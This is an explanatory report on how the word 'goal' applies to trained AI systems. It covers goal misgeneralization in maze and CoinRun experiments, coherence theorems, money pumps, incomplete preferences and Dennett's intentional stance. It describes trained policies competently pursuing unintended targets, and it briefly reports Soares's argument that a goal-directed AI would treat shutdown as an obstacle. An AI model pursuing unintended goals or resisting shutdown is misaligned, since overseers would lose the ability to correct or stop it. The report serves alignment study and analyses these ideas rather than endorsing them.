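# Levels of description in disputes over what goals a trained AI system has

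## The dispute and the background it needs

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers intend, often argue about what a trained AI system wants. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and some arises because "goal" has several meanings, so a statement about a system's goals can be true in one sense and false in another. In one long-running version of the argument, shard theorists expect training to leave a system with many separate desires that switch on and off with the situation, while coherence theorists expect a capable enough system to act as if it pursued a single consistent aim. Understanding either side requires some knowledge of how training works and what it leaves undetermined.

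### Training, reward and policy

A neural network does arithmetic in layers. It takes in numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, combines them layer after layer with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and outputs other numbers. The weights are mostly random at the start, so the output is useless. Training improves it by gradient descent. A program runs the network on examples, scores the output, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the score, and shifts every weight slightly in the better direction. It repeats this process, often millions of times.

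For a language model in its first phase of training, the score measures how well the model predicts the next piece of text. In reinforcement learning the network acts in an environment, and the designers attach a number, the reward, to the events they want. What the network learns is a policy, the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define it as a function that gives a probability to each available action in each situation. Training pushes up the policy's expected return, the average over many runs of

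r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.999, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 90 per cent of one that arrives at once, and quicker routes to the reward score higher. When some actions bring in more than the algorithm expected, it changes the weights so that those actions become more probable in similar situations.

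The reward changes the network's weights during training, but the finished network need not have the reward, or the training score, as its goal. Quintin Pope, a leading shard theorist, made this point about language models in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. Developers trained GPT-4 to reduce its prediction error, but in Pope's view that is not GPT-4's goal, except perhaps under some very odd prompt.

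Gradient descent also responds only to behaviour that occurs in training. A commenter on LawrenceC's summary of shard theory compares the trainer to a person hiring a dog-sitter. The owner can reject a candidate who steals during the interview, but cannot observe what the candidate will do alone in the house. Similarly, a trained policy produces some action for every possible observation, including a vast number that never came up in training. Another commenter fairly replies that reinforcement-learning systems often keep scoring well in new situations of the same general kind. Problems arise when the new situations differ in some respect that training never varied.

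People ask about a system's goals because testing covers only a limited set of cases, and a goal, if the system has one, is a compact way to predict its behaviour in the rest. Anyone who knows that a system steers towards cheese can guess its route through a maze it has never entered. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) give this as their reason for studying goals. They add that tests of behaviour alone can mislead, since a system may look well aligned until it meets a case where its goal and the intended one lead to different actions.

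### The maze network

This report's recurring example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It uses a simple video game in which a mouse earns a reward by finding its way through a maze to a piece of cheese. A program generates a new maze each time, so memorising one route doesn't help. In the original game the cheese can be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues always placed it in the top-right corner and trained a network, which takes an image of the maze as input, for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. When they then put the cheese back at random spots, the mouse ignored it and went to the top-right corner, navigating as skilfully as before.

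They repeated the experiment with the cheese placed at random inside a square region at the top right, and varied the size of the region between training runs. The wider the region, the more often the network found cheese placed elsewhere, although location still influenced it until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues later studied the internal workings of one network from this family, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, and edited its internal activity to redirect the mouse. This report calls it "the maze network". It has about 3.5 million weights.

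Its behaviour is more mixed than that of the network whose cheese never moved. In some new mazes the mouse goes to the cheese, in others to the corner, and in a few to neither. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them. To find out whether the rest were accidents, they tried to predict each outcome from three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The prediction was right 82.4 per cent of the time, against 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". For a given number of steps, the mouse was more likely to reach cheese that was closer in a straight line. The eleven-point improvement is evidence that the choice depends on the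 situation, though the prediction was still wrong in more than one maze in six.

When the cheese always sits exactly in the corner during training, "it wants cheese" and "it wants the corner" predict the same move at every square of every maze. An observer who had seen only the training could not use it to decide between them, even with a million more mazes of the same kind. For the 5 × 5 network the two descriptions match a little less closely, because the cheese could lie a few squares from the corner. But something like "it wants the top-right area, and cheese once the cheese is close" still fits everything that happened in training, as does "it wants cheese".

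The ambiguity can also involve features other than position, such as colour and shape. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training reward was consistent with either colour or shape as the target, so the preference for colour came from the network's own biases.

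Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues define it as a system earning little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise something other than the reward its designers chose. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the system fails to act competently. They consider goal misgeneralization more dangerous because, although an incompetent system can cause accidents, a competent one can use all its skill to pursue the wrong target.

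They proposed a test for "acts capably" that compares two explanations of the path a system follows. Either an agent is heading for a particular square, or a device is responding by fixed rules to whatever is in front of it. The path counts as goal-directed if it is more probable under the first explanation. They tried this on artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid. The probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the place where the target used to be, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. The calculation becomes unmanageable in large environments, so for the trained networks they instead named a plausible goal that fitted the behaviour, and accepted that other goals might fit it too.

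Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that the wrong goal can survive training even when a few training mazes distinguish it from the right one. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the substitute goal (the corner) is also best for the true one (the cheese). Suppose that a share α of the training mazes distinguish the two goals, and that returns range from 0 to 1. A policy that always heads for the corner loses nothing on the non-distinguishing mazes and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops short of the best possible score, say within ε of it, so it can end with the corner-seeking policy if α is no larger than ε. If one training maze in a thousand is distinguishing, the policy loses at most a thousandth of the available return in training, but it fails almost everywhere when all the mazes are distinguishing. The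 theorem shows that training can produce such a policy. It does not address how likely that is, which depends on the policies the network and the algorithm favour.

More varied training is the obvious remedy, and it works fairly well. Langosco and colleagues also studied CoinRun, a game in which a character runs rightwards past obstacles to a coin at the end of the level. Their network learned to run to the end and mostly ignored a coin placed elsewhere, but placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the result and found that scattering the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for the network to handle coins anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose the training levels on which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible performance.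 A perfected version of this method would provably prevent the failure, but current versions only made it rarer. All these remedies require designers who can produce situations where the intended and unintended goals lead to different behaviour, and who can reward the right behaviour in them.

### Levels of description

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, drew a distinction that helps in working out what goal the maze network has. In *Vision* (1982), he held that a full account of anything that processes information has three levels. Boza's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* reproduces the questions that belong to each. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its input and output and what procedure it uses to get from one to the other. The implementational level covers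 how physical parts carry out that procedure.

Marr's own illustration was a cash register. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, describes it at three levels. The top level is the theory of addition, under which adding zero changes nothing and the order of the items makes no difference, among other rules. The middle level is a procedure that adds the rightmost digits first and carries if the sum exceeds 9. To add 27 and 15, the machine adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 2, 1 and the carried 1 to get 4, so the total is 42. The bottom level consists of wires and transistors.

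Someone who says a cash register adds up the bill and someone who says it switches transistors are both right, and neither account can replace the other. A shopkeeper deciding whether to trust the total needs the first account, while a repairer needs the second. An old register with cogs instead of transistors would have the same top-level description, adding up the bill, but a different physical description at the bottom. A register that worked in binary would also add up the bill, but would differ at the middle level, which describes how it represents and calculates the numbers. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) likewise hold that each level in Marr's scheme has a distinct role in explaining the same mechanism, and that once those roles are clear, it is fairly easy to see how the levels relate.

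A level of description here means a way of describing a system that has its own vocabulary and its own standard of success. True descriptions at different levels do not conflict, but a description can still be wrong. It can conflict with another description at the same level. For example, if the register adds from the right, it does not look its answers up in a table. Evidence from one level can also expose an error at another. A repairer who finds that the carrying mechanism has broken knows that "it adds" is no longer true.

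### Three senses of "goal" and two camps

The senses of "goal" that matter in the alignment debate do not line up one to one with Marr's levels, but they too describe a single system in different vocabularies and succeed or fail by different standards:

- A goal in the behavioural sense is an outcome that a system brings about from many starting points and despite many obstacles.
- A goal in the intentional-stance sense, named after an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a desire that an observer attributes to a system, together with beliefs, because the attribution predicts what it does.
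- A goal in the mechanistic sense is a structure inside the system that represents an outcome and causes actions towards it.

CoinRun shows that a system's behaviour can differ from what its internal structure suggests. The training method uses two linked networks: an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. They then made the wall passable. If the actor had shared the critic's target, it would have stopped there, but in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Someone who inspected the critic and concluded that the system's goal was the wall would have predicted the wrong behaviour. The critic assigns value to an outcome but no longer drives the actions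 once training is over, so it meets only half of the mechanistic definition.

Shard theorists tend to start with a system's internal computations. In the theory that Pope and Alex Turner developed, first for humans, a shard is a context-dependent computation that influences decisions and has been shaped by past reinforcement. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the research centre CHAI, where Turner then worked, gives the example of a person who feels rewarded when a friend smiles. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, forming a "friendship-shard" that inclines the person to seek the friend's company when the friend is near. On this view, a trained AI system will also have many such influences, and which of them prevail will depend on the circumstances. Shard theorists expect to find systems like the maze network, which heads for cheese when cheese looks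 close and for the corner otherwise.

Coherence theorists begin from what a system achieves. They expect capable agents to act as expected-utility maximisers, whose choices always have the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) bases this on coherence theorems, which show mathematically that an agent whose choices fit no such scale is passing up some strategy that would serve it strictly better. Yudkowsky is explicit that this proves nothing about what goes on in the agent's head. *Resources for Chapter 3*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also defines "wants" by behaviour: an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, adapting as circumstances change, whether or not it has anything like human feelings.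 The prediction concerns systems far more capable than a mouse in a maze, so a coherence theorist can accept everything Mini and colleagues report about the maze network and still expect a powerful enough successor to stop wavering between the cheese and the corner.

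## Goals as patterns of choice

The behavioural sense of "goal" matches what Nate Soares (2023) calls wanting "in the behaviorist sense" in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. An AI wants an outcome in this sense if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Soares makes no claim about what happens inside the AI.

The essay's main illustration is a blender. Nobody would say an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, because it blends whatever its owner puts in. But suppose a blender full of oranges spat them out, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself into a socket. People might then start talking about its goals, although they would know no more about its mechanism than before.

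A chess program meets the definition within a narrow field. Each of the opponent's moves is an obstacle, and a strong program reaches checkmate anyway. Soares points out that being able to win however the opponent plays is the same as being able to steer the board reliably into checkmate. But the program does nothing about an opponent who gets up and leaves. The more kinds of obstacle a system can get around, the more strongly it wants something in this sense. Langosco and colleagues' mouse, which ran to the corner of every new maze, wanted the corner in this sense. The maze network wanted cheese less strongly, because it sometimes went to the corner instead.

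In 2023, AI systems did badly at long projects and seemed to want little, which reassured some commentators. Soares argued that these were nearly the same fact. Long projects in an unpredictable world keep going wrong, so only a system that keeps turning back towards its target will finish one. Soares concedes that this is almost a tautology, and given the definition it is. It leaves open which outcome the system steers towards and how far its persistence extends. Soares expects the outcome to differ from the one the designers trained for, much as humans evolved under pressure to leave descendants and then invented birth control. Soares also infers that such a system would treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle, but that inference needs a separate argument.

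### Where the system ends

We have to decide what belongs to a system before we can say what it reliably brings about. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that there are usually several reasonable ways to draw this boundary. They cite Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. For a learning program, the boundary might include the whole neural network and its random-number generator, or only the network's last few layers. The choice matters because even the best available policy can change with the boundary.

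Whether a language model has a goal can depend on what is counted as part of the system. The model alone maps a stretch of text to probabilities for what comes next. Depending on the text, it will argue for a tax or against it, and play chess well or imitate a beginner. Hardly any outcome in the world comes about regardless of the text it starts from. If we add a fixed prompt that tells it to win a game of chess, and a person who relays the moves, the combination steers the board towards checkmate. If we instead add a program that runs the model in a loop, lets it execute commands and feeds the results back to it, the whole system may keep at a task through repeated failures, searching for a missing file or repairing a program that has crashed. So two people who disagree over whether "the model has no goals" or "it wants to finish the job" may both be right, the first about the model alone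 and the second about the model with its prompt and tools.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of boundary arbitrary. That seems too strong when someone has a practical question to answer. A company that sells the model with tools attached, for example, needs to know what the model and tools do together. But they do show that a statement about what "the AI" wants is incomplete unless it specifies the boundary. Tests of a model under one prompt also provide little evidence about how the same weights behave under another.

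### Why every behaviour maximises something

Coherence theorists often put the behavioural claim in mathematical terms, saying that a capable agent will act as if it maximised expected utility. Without further conditions, this is true of any behaviour. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, made the argument for this well known in the field. The argument uses the idea of a history, a record of everything a system observes and does from start to finish. It starts with an arbitrary policy, which we assume for now never acts at random.

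1. Say that a history matches the policy if every action in it is the one the policy takes after the observations and actions up to that point.
2. Define a utility function U over histories, with U = 1 for every history that matches and U = 0 for every other.
3. Run the policy. Whatever the environment does, each action is the one the policy takes, so the history matches. The policy gets utility 1 with certainty, and its expected utility is therefore 1.
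4. No history has a utility above 1, so no policy can have an expected utility above 1. The policy maximises expected utility.

A rival policy that departs from the original with probability q scores 1 − q. If the original policy acts at random, the same construction works by assigning a utility of 1 to every history that policy could produce. The original policy still scores 1, but other policies may now tie with it.

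The proof covers a robot that twitches because a random-number generator drives its motors, and it would also cover the maze network if it had turned left at every junction. The utility function is just the policy written in another form. An observer has to know what the system does in every situation before working out which histories get a 1, so the function gives no new predictions. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah as arguing that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The commenter accepts this argument as sound, but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

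Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour have long known a similar result. Abel and colleagues note that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. They also point out that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be interpreted as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock.

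The claim has content only if the observer restricts which utility functions count. One option is to let utility depend only on outcomes, such as the final state of the world, and not on how the agent reaches them. Suppose an agent values money but pays for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. If it could have kept what it had, it is not maximising utility in this sense. But this restriction is a substantial assumption about the agent. People care about keeping promises as well as about results, and a reviewer of Soares's essay suggests that an AI could also pursue a distant goal while wanting to act with integrity.

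An observer can also require that a goal have a simple description. "Reach the top-right corner" is short and covers thousands of mazes, whereas a list of matching histories is at least as long as the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Soares's condition about obstacles also helps, because it requires the same outcome in situations that the observer did not use to guess the goal. The corner-seeking mouse meets this condition when the experimenters generate a new maze, but the twitching robot does not, because every outcome depends on where it starts or what gets in its way.

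None of these restrictions follows from the mathematics of expected utility. The best reason to expect them to hold is that developers often train AI systems on results. If the reward depends on the state a system ends up in, training will remove policies that waste effort returning to the same states, and the remaining policies should behave as if they had preferences over outcomes. This is a good argument, but it depends on how a system is trained, so it applies less directly to a language model that has only learned to predict the next piece of text.

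### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, worked out when a set of preferences amounts to maximising expected utility. Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70 per cent chance of cheese and a 30 per cent chance of nothing. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with a single entry. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models against the theorem's four axioms, and Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, both set them out:

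- **Completeness.** For any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both.
- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance p of Y, when the remaining probability goes to the same third lottery Z in both cases.
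- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

Continuity excludes an agent that would never accept even the slightest risk of some outcome, however large the improvement on offer. Independence excludes an agent that prefers tea to coffee but prefers a coin toss between coffee and nothing to a coin toss between tea and nothing.

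The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u gives each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where the x's are the possible outcomes and the p's their probabilities.

To see where the numbers come from, suppose that an agent likes cheese best, then the corner, then nothing. We can set u(cheese) = 1 and u(nothing) = 0. We then vary the chance of cheese in a gamble between cheese and nothing until the agent finds the gamble exactly as good as getting the corner for certain. If that happens at a 60 per cent chance of cheese, then u(corner) = 0.6. The function now predicts choices that nobody has observed. The agent will take a 70 per cent chance of cheese over the corner, and the corner over a 50 per cent chance of cheese. The scale is arbitrary.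 Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 5 gives 15, 11 and 5, and the agent's choices stay the same. As *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes, two utility functions that represent the same preferences in this way can differ only by such a change of scale.

So the theorem can compress an enormous number of choices into one number per outcome, but only for an agent that already satisfies the axioms. It also leaves open what counts as an outcome. If entire histories count, the utility function can still be the empty one from Shah's argument. If the agent faces no uncertainty, the independence and continuity axioms place no constraints on its choices, and the utility function only ranks outcomes.

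### Money pumps

The usual argument is that a capable agent should satisfy the axioms because an agent that violates them will lose something it values. Philosophers call the standard demonstration of this a money pump.

Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will always pay 1 to swap a drink for one it prefers. It starts with tea and 10 in cash. It pays a trader 1 to swap the tea for juice, another 1 to swap the juice for coffee, and another 1 to swap the coffee for tea. It now has the tea it started with and 7 in cash, and the trader can repeat the cycle until the cash runs out. These preferences violate transitivity, and no utility function can represent them, because tea would need a higher number than coffee, coffee than juice, and juice than tea.

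The agent in this example is shortsighted. If it knew all three offers in advance, it would see that taking the coffee leads to tea. Since it prefers juice to tea, it would stop after one swap, with the juice and 9. Philosophers have therefore devised more elaborate sequences of offers, designed to exploit even an agent that knows all the offers in advance.

It also matters whether the agent sees the cycle as a loss. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future effects of AI, gives the example of a round trip to Paris. The traveller pays to go and to come back, and ends up at home with less money, but if they wanted the trip, nobody has exploited them. The drinker might likewise enjoy variety and consider 3 a fair price for it. The money pump reveals a mistake only if tea at the end is, for this agent, the same outcome as tea at the start. The argument therefore depends on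 the same sort of restriction that the triviality result showed to be necessary.

An agent may lose little even if its inconsistent choices leave it open to exploitation. Three company directors can each have a consistent ranking of plans X, Y and Z and still produce a cycle when they vote. If one ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and the last Z, X, Y, majorities of two to one favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Companies with voting boards have long survived, presumably because few outsiders can exploit the cycles. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites an argument by the philosopher Adam Bales that behaving as an expected-utility maximiser can take a lot of resources and bring only limited benefits. An agent with finite time and computing power may do better by tolerating some inconsistency.

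AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes agents as likely to become more coherent, other things being equal, and adds that coherence is compatible with any observed behaviour. Money pumps can't support a much stronger claim. Inconsistency leaves an agent open to them, but the size of that disadvantage depends on how often the agent meets the relevant offers and what resources it would need to become consistent.

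### The dispute over completeness

Yudkowsky and others claim that, according to coherence theorems, any agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley's objection goes further: he examined the theorems cited for this claim and found that none of them establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and its relatives concern how preferences can be represented and do not involve losses. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they constrain only beliefs. For example, someone who gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 will pay 0.60 for a bet on each, and will lose 0.20 overall because exactly one bet pays out 1. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding dominated strategies with maximising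 expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

Part of this dispute is about wording. In the comments on the essay, Thornley objects only to saying that a theorem rules out every agent except the expected-utility maximiser, and has no objection to saying that there are theorems relevant to coherence. The substantive issue is the completeness axiom, which has had doubters from the start. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) records that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought it "very dubious" that the idealisation was appropriate. According to *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), the economist Robert Aumann thought completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms.

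Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it has to do something when it faces two options, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh dollar. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it. The egg and the album would need equal utility, because the person prefers neither, and the egg with a dollar would need more utility than the egg alone, because it is better. The egg with a dollar would then have more utility than the album, even though the person doesn't prefer it to the album.

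There is a money pump for this case too. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between these and the album, so it may swap them for the album. It has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may swap again. It then has the egg without the dollar, which is worse by its own standards than what it started with. But its preferences didn't require it to make both swaps, and Thornley proposes a policy that prevents the loss, which is never to choose an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent keeps the album and refuses the egg alone, because it has already given up the egg and the dollar.

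Thornley proves that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can work out what it will do later. The policy could force such a choice only if the agent had turned down some option A and every remaining option was worse than A. An agent that could see this coming would not have turned A down. The policy therefore protects the agent against every money pump for completeness, even though its preferences remain incomplete. This also weakens the money-pump arguments for the other axioms, because the most thorough set, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assumes completeness in arguing for transitivity, independence and continuity.

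#### The pizza contract

John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Wentworth had earlier held that agents with incomplete preferences need not choose dominated strategies, but changed his mind because of an argument he credits to Soares. The paper models such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto any trade. In its example, John and David share a pizza. John assigns a utility of 3 to pepperoni, 2 to mushroom and 1 to anchovy, while David assigns 3 to anchovy, 2 to pepperoni and 1 to mushroom. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

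A simple case shows how the vetoes leave both of them worse off. Half the time they have mushroom and are offered only anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and are offered only pepperoni. With the vetoes in force, they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, for an average utility of 1.5 for John and 2 for David. If they sign a contract beforehand in which each gives up the veto, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises the averages to 2 and 2.5. If the two offers are not equally common, they can make one of the promises depend on a random draw, so that the overall probability of anchovy stays the same and some of the probability of mushroom shifts to pepperoni.

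The contract gives the pair a complete ranking: pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to commit itself to complete ones. They acknowledge that the argument is informal and assumes that both members expect the same offers. They also acknowledge that it assumes the members think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This makes sense if a farsighted designer or training process shapes a shortsighted agent, but much less sense for one agent managing its own affairs.

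Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) shows that an agent that thinks ahead can get the benefit without the contract. Under Petersen's rule, the agent compares whole plans and never follows one that was strictly worse than another acceptable plan. Petersen proves that such an agent avoids both sure losses and missed sure gains, even when it is uncertain what will happen. In the pizza case there are four plans, since the agent can accept or refuse each of the two offers. Refusing both gives John 1.5 and David 2, which is worse for both than accepting both, so the rule excludes refusing both and allows the other three plans.

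However, each of those three plans fits some complete ranking. David alone would accept anchovy and refuse pepperoni, John alone would do the reverse, and accepting both fits the ranking in the contract. A commenter on Petersen's article objects along these lines that the rule does not prevent the agent's preferences from becoming complete, but only makes them complete at the first moment. Petersen had already addressed a similar worry in the article with the example of a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will arrive, but it could just as well have gone to the water. The commenter has a point about a single run, because an observer could not distinguish Petersen's agent from a maximiser. But the difference can show over many fresh starts, because the agent may follow David's ranking on Monday and John's on Tuesday,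 and keep alternating after someone slightly improves one of the options. A maximiser with fixed utilities would alternate only if the options were exactly tied, and the slightest improvement to one would end the tie.

Petersen also considers agents that do not know which options may turn up. Their behaviour can drift towards a complete ranking, but Petersen proves that some sets of options stay unranked no matter how many choices the agent faces.

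*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that, given a rich enough set of options, an agent with gaps in its preferences cannot satisfy both independence and another plausible principle. This principle says that nobody should prefer one gamble to another without preferring at least one possible result of the first to at least one possible result of the second. Suppose someone cannot rank two apples, or two oranges, against one of each. The standard way to model such gaps gives the person several utility functions and counts one option as better only if it has a higher expected value on all of them. If each function adds up the value of the fruit, a coin toss between two apples and two oranges has the same expected value as one of each, so the coin toss with a penny added is better on every function. Yet the person may prefer neither two apples and a penny nor two oranges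 and a penny to one of each, which violates the principle.

This matters for AI safety because Thornley hopes to use gaps to build an agent that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. In the same comment thread, a critic challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that did not seem "very dumb". Thornley replied, "Working on it." Thornley and Petersen have shown that an agent with gaps can avoid dominated strategies, so avoiding them does not by itself push agents towards expected-utility maximisation. But the challenge is fair, because they have not shown that ordinary training would produce such an agent or keep its gaps open.

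### Two readings of "preference"

In these theorems, "preference" can mean either a disposition to choose or a mental state, a comparison the agent makes that helps explain its choices. The mathematics is the same either way, but the conclusions it supports are different.

If preferences are dispositions, the axioms describe a pattern in behaviour, and researchers can test for it. They first need a rule for turning variable behaviour into preferences, because a language model may answer A one time and B the next. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the axioms as restrictions to check before interpreting a model's choices as stable preferences. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) similarly argues that researchers have to decide how strongly choices must favour one option to count as a preference. It adds that variation alone is not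 a sign of irrationality, since an agent with one fixed ranking can make errors.

Such tests can miss the gaps that Thornley has in mind. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* includes a "completeness index", the probability that the model picks one of the options on the menu. A model that always answers A or B gets a perfect score, but it might still have a gap between them, like the person with the egg and the album. A better test would also offer a slightly improved A. Suppose the model splits evenly between A and B, nearly always takes the improved A over the original, and still splits evenly between the improved A and B. Simple indifference with a little noise would not produce that pattern, but a model that drew a new complete ranking for each choice, with a fluctuating value for B, could. Separate choices may therefore not be enough to distinguish a gap from a ranking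 that keeps changing.

On the dispositional reading, the theorem supports the claim that if a system's choices among a fixed set of outcomes satisfy the axioms, one utility function will predict the rest of its choices among lotteries over those outcomes. Researchers have to fix the outcomes before observing the choices, or they can explain away any apparent inconsistency by redescribing the outcomes as different. The theorem doesn't show why the system chooses as it does, since the system might calculate expected utilities or follow a large collection of habits that happen to agree.

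If preferences are mental states, completeness is a claim about psychology. An agent can pick the album without having judged it at least as good as the egg. The theorem then shows that comparisons satisfying the axioms fit a single scale, but not that the agent stores that scale anywhere. To predict behaviour from the theorem, one also has to know that the agent makes such comparisons and that they control what it does. Evaluation and behaviour differed in CoinRun, where the critic network gave high values to positions by the wall while the actor ran straight through.

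The two readings also differ in what they imply about a money pump. An agent with mental preferences has a reason of its own to change if it notices that it has paid 3 for nothing. A system with only dispositions to choose has lost 3 by the trader's accounts, but it will keep swapping unless something outside it, such as a training process that penalises the loss, changes those dispositions.

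## Goals as the attributions that best predict a system

Daniel Dennett proposed a way to attribute beliefs and desires to a system without first finding them inside it. In *True Believers* (1981), he compared three strategies for predicting what something will do, which he called stances.

An observer who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. An observer who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what its makers designed it to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and the observer then has to return to the physical stance.

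The intentional stance is another shortcut. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given what it could observe and what it ought to want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone playing against a chess program can predict, without knowing anything about its code, that it will leave a knight alone because it would lose a rook a few moves after taking it. The stance seldom picks out a single move, but Dennett points out that it typically reduces a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

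Dennett goes further and holds that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably, over a wide range of cases, really has beliefs and desires, and that having them consists of nothing more than being predictable in this way.

Defining a system's goals as the attributions that best predict its behaviour seems to give everything goals. Dennett raises this problem with a lectern, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. But we already knew that, and we chose the belief and the desire to match, just as Shah's utility function assigns a 1 to whatever a policy does. A chess player who uses the intentional stance to predict an opponent's moves learns something new, and usually has no other practical way of learning it.

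### What is objective and what depends on the observer

Dennett argues that observers are free to take the intentional stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact, even for observers who could predict without it. He imagines Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict everything on Wall Street particle by particle, including the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who did not see this would miss a real pattern, which a description in terms of beliefs and desires captures.

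In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of its elements, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, listing the dots in a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits. If ten black dots always follow ten white ones, a short rule can replace the list. If nine dots break the rule, the rule and the nine positions, at about ten bits each, still take far fewer than 900 bits. Beliefs and desires belong to a short description of a vast amount of behaviour, and that description, like the rule for the dots, can have exceptions.

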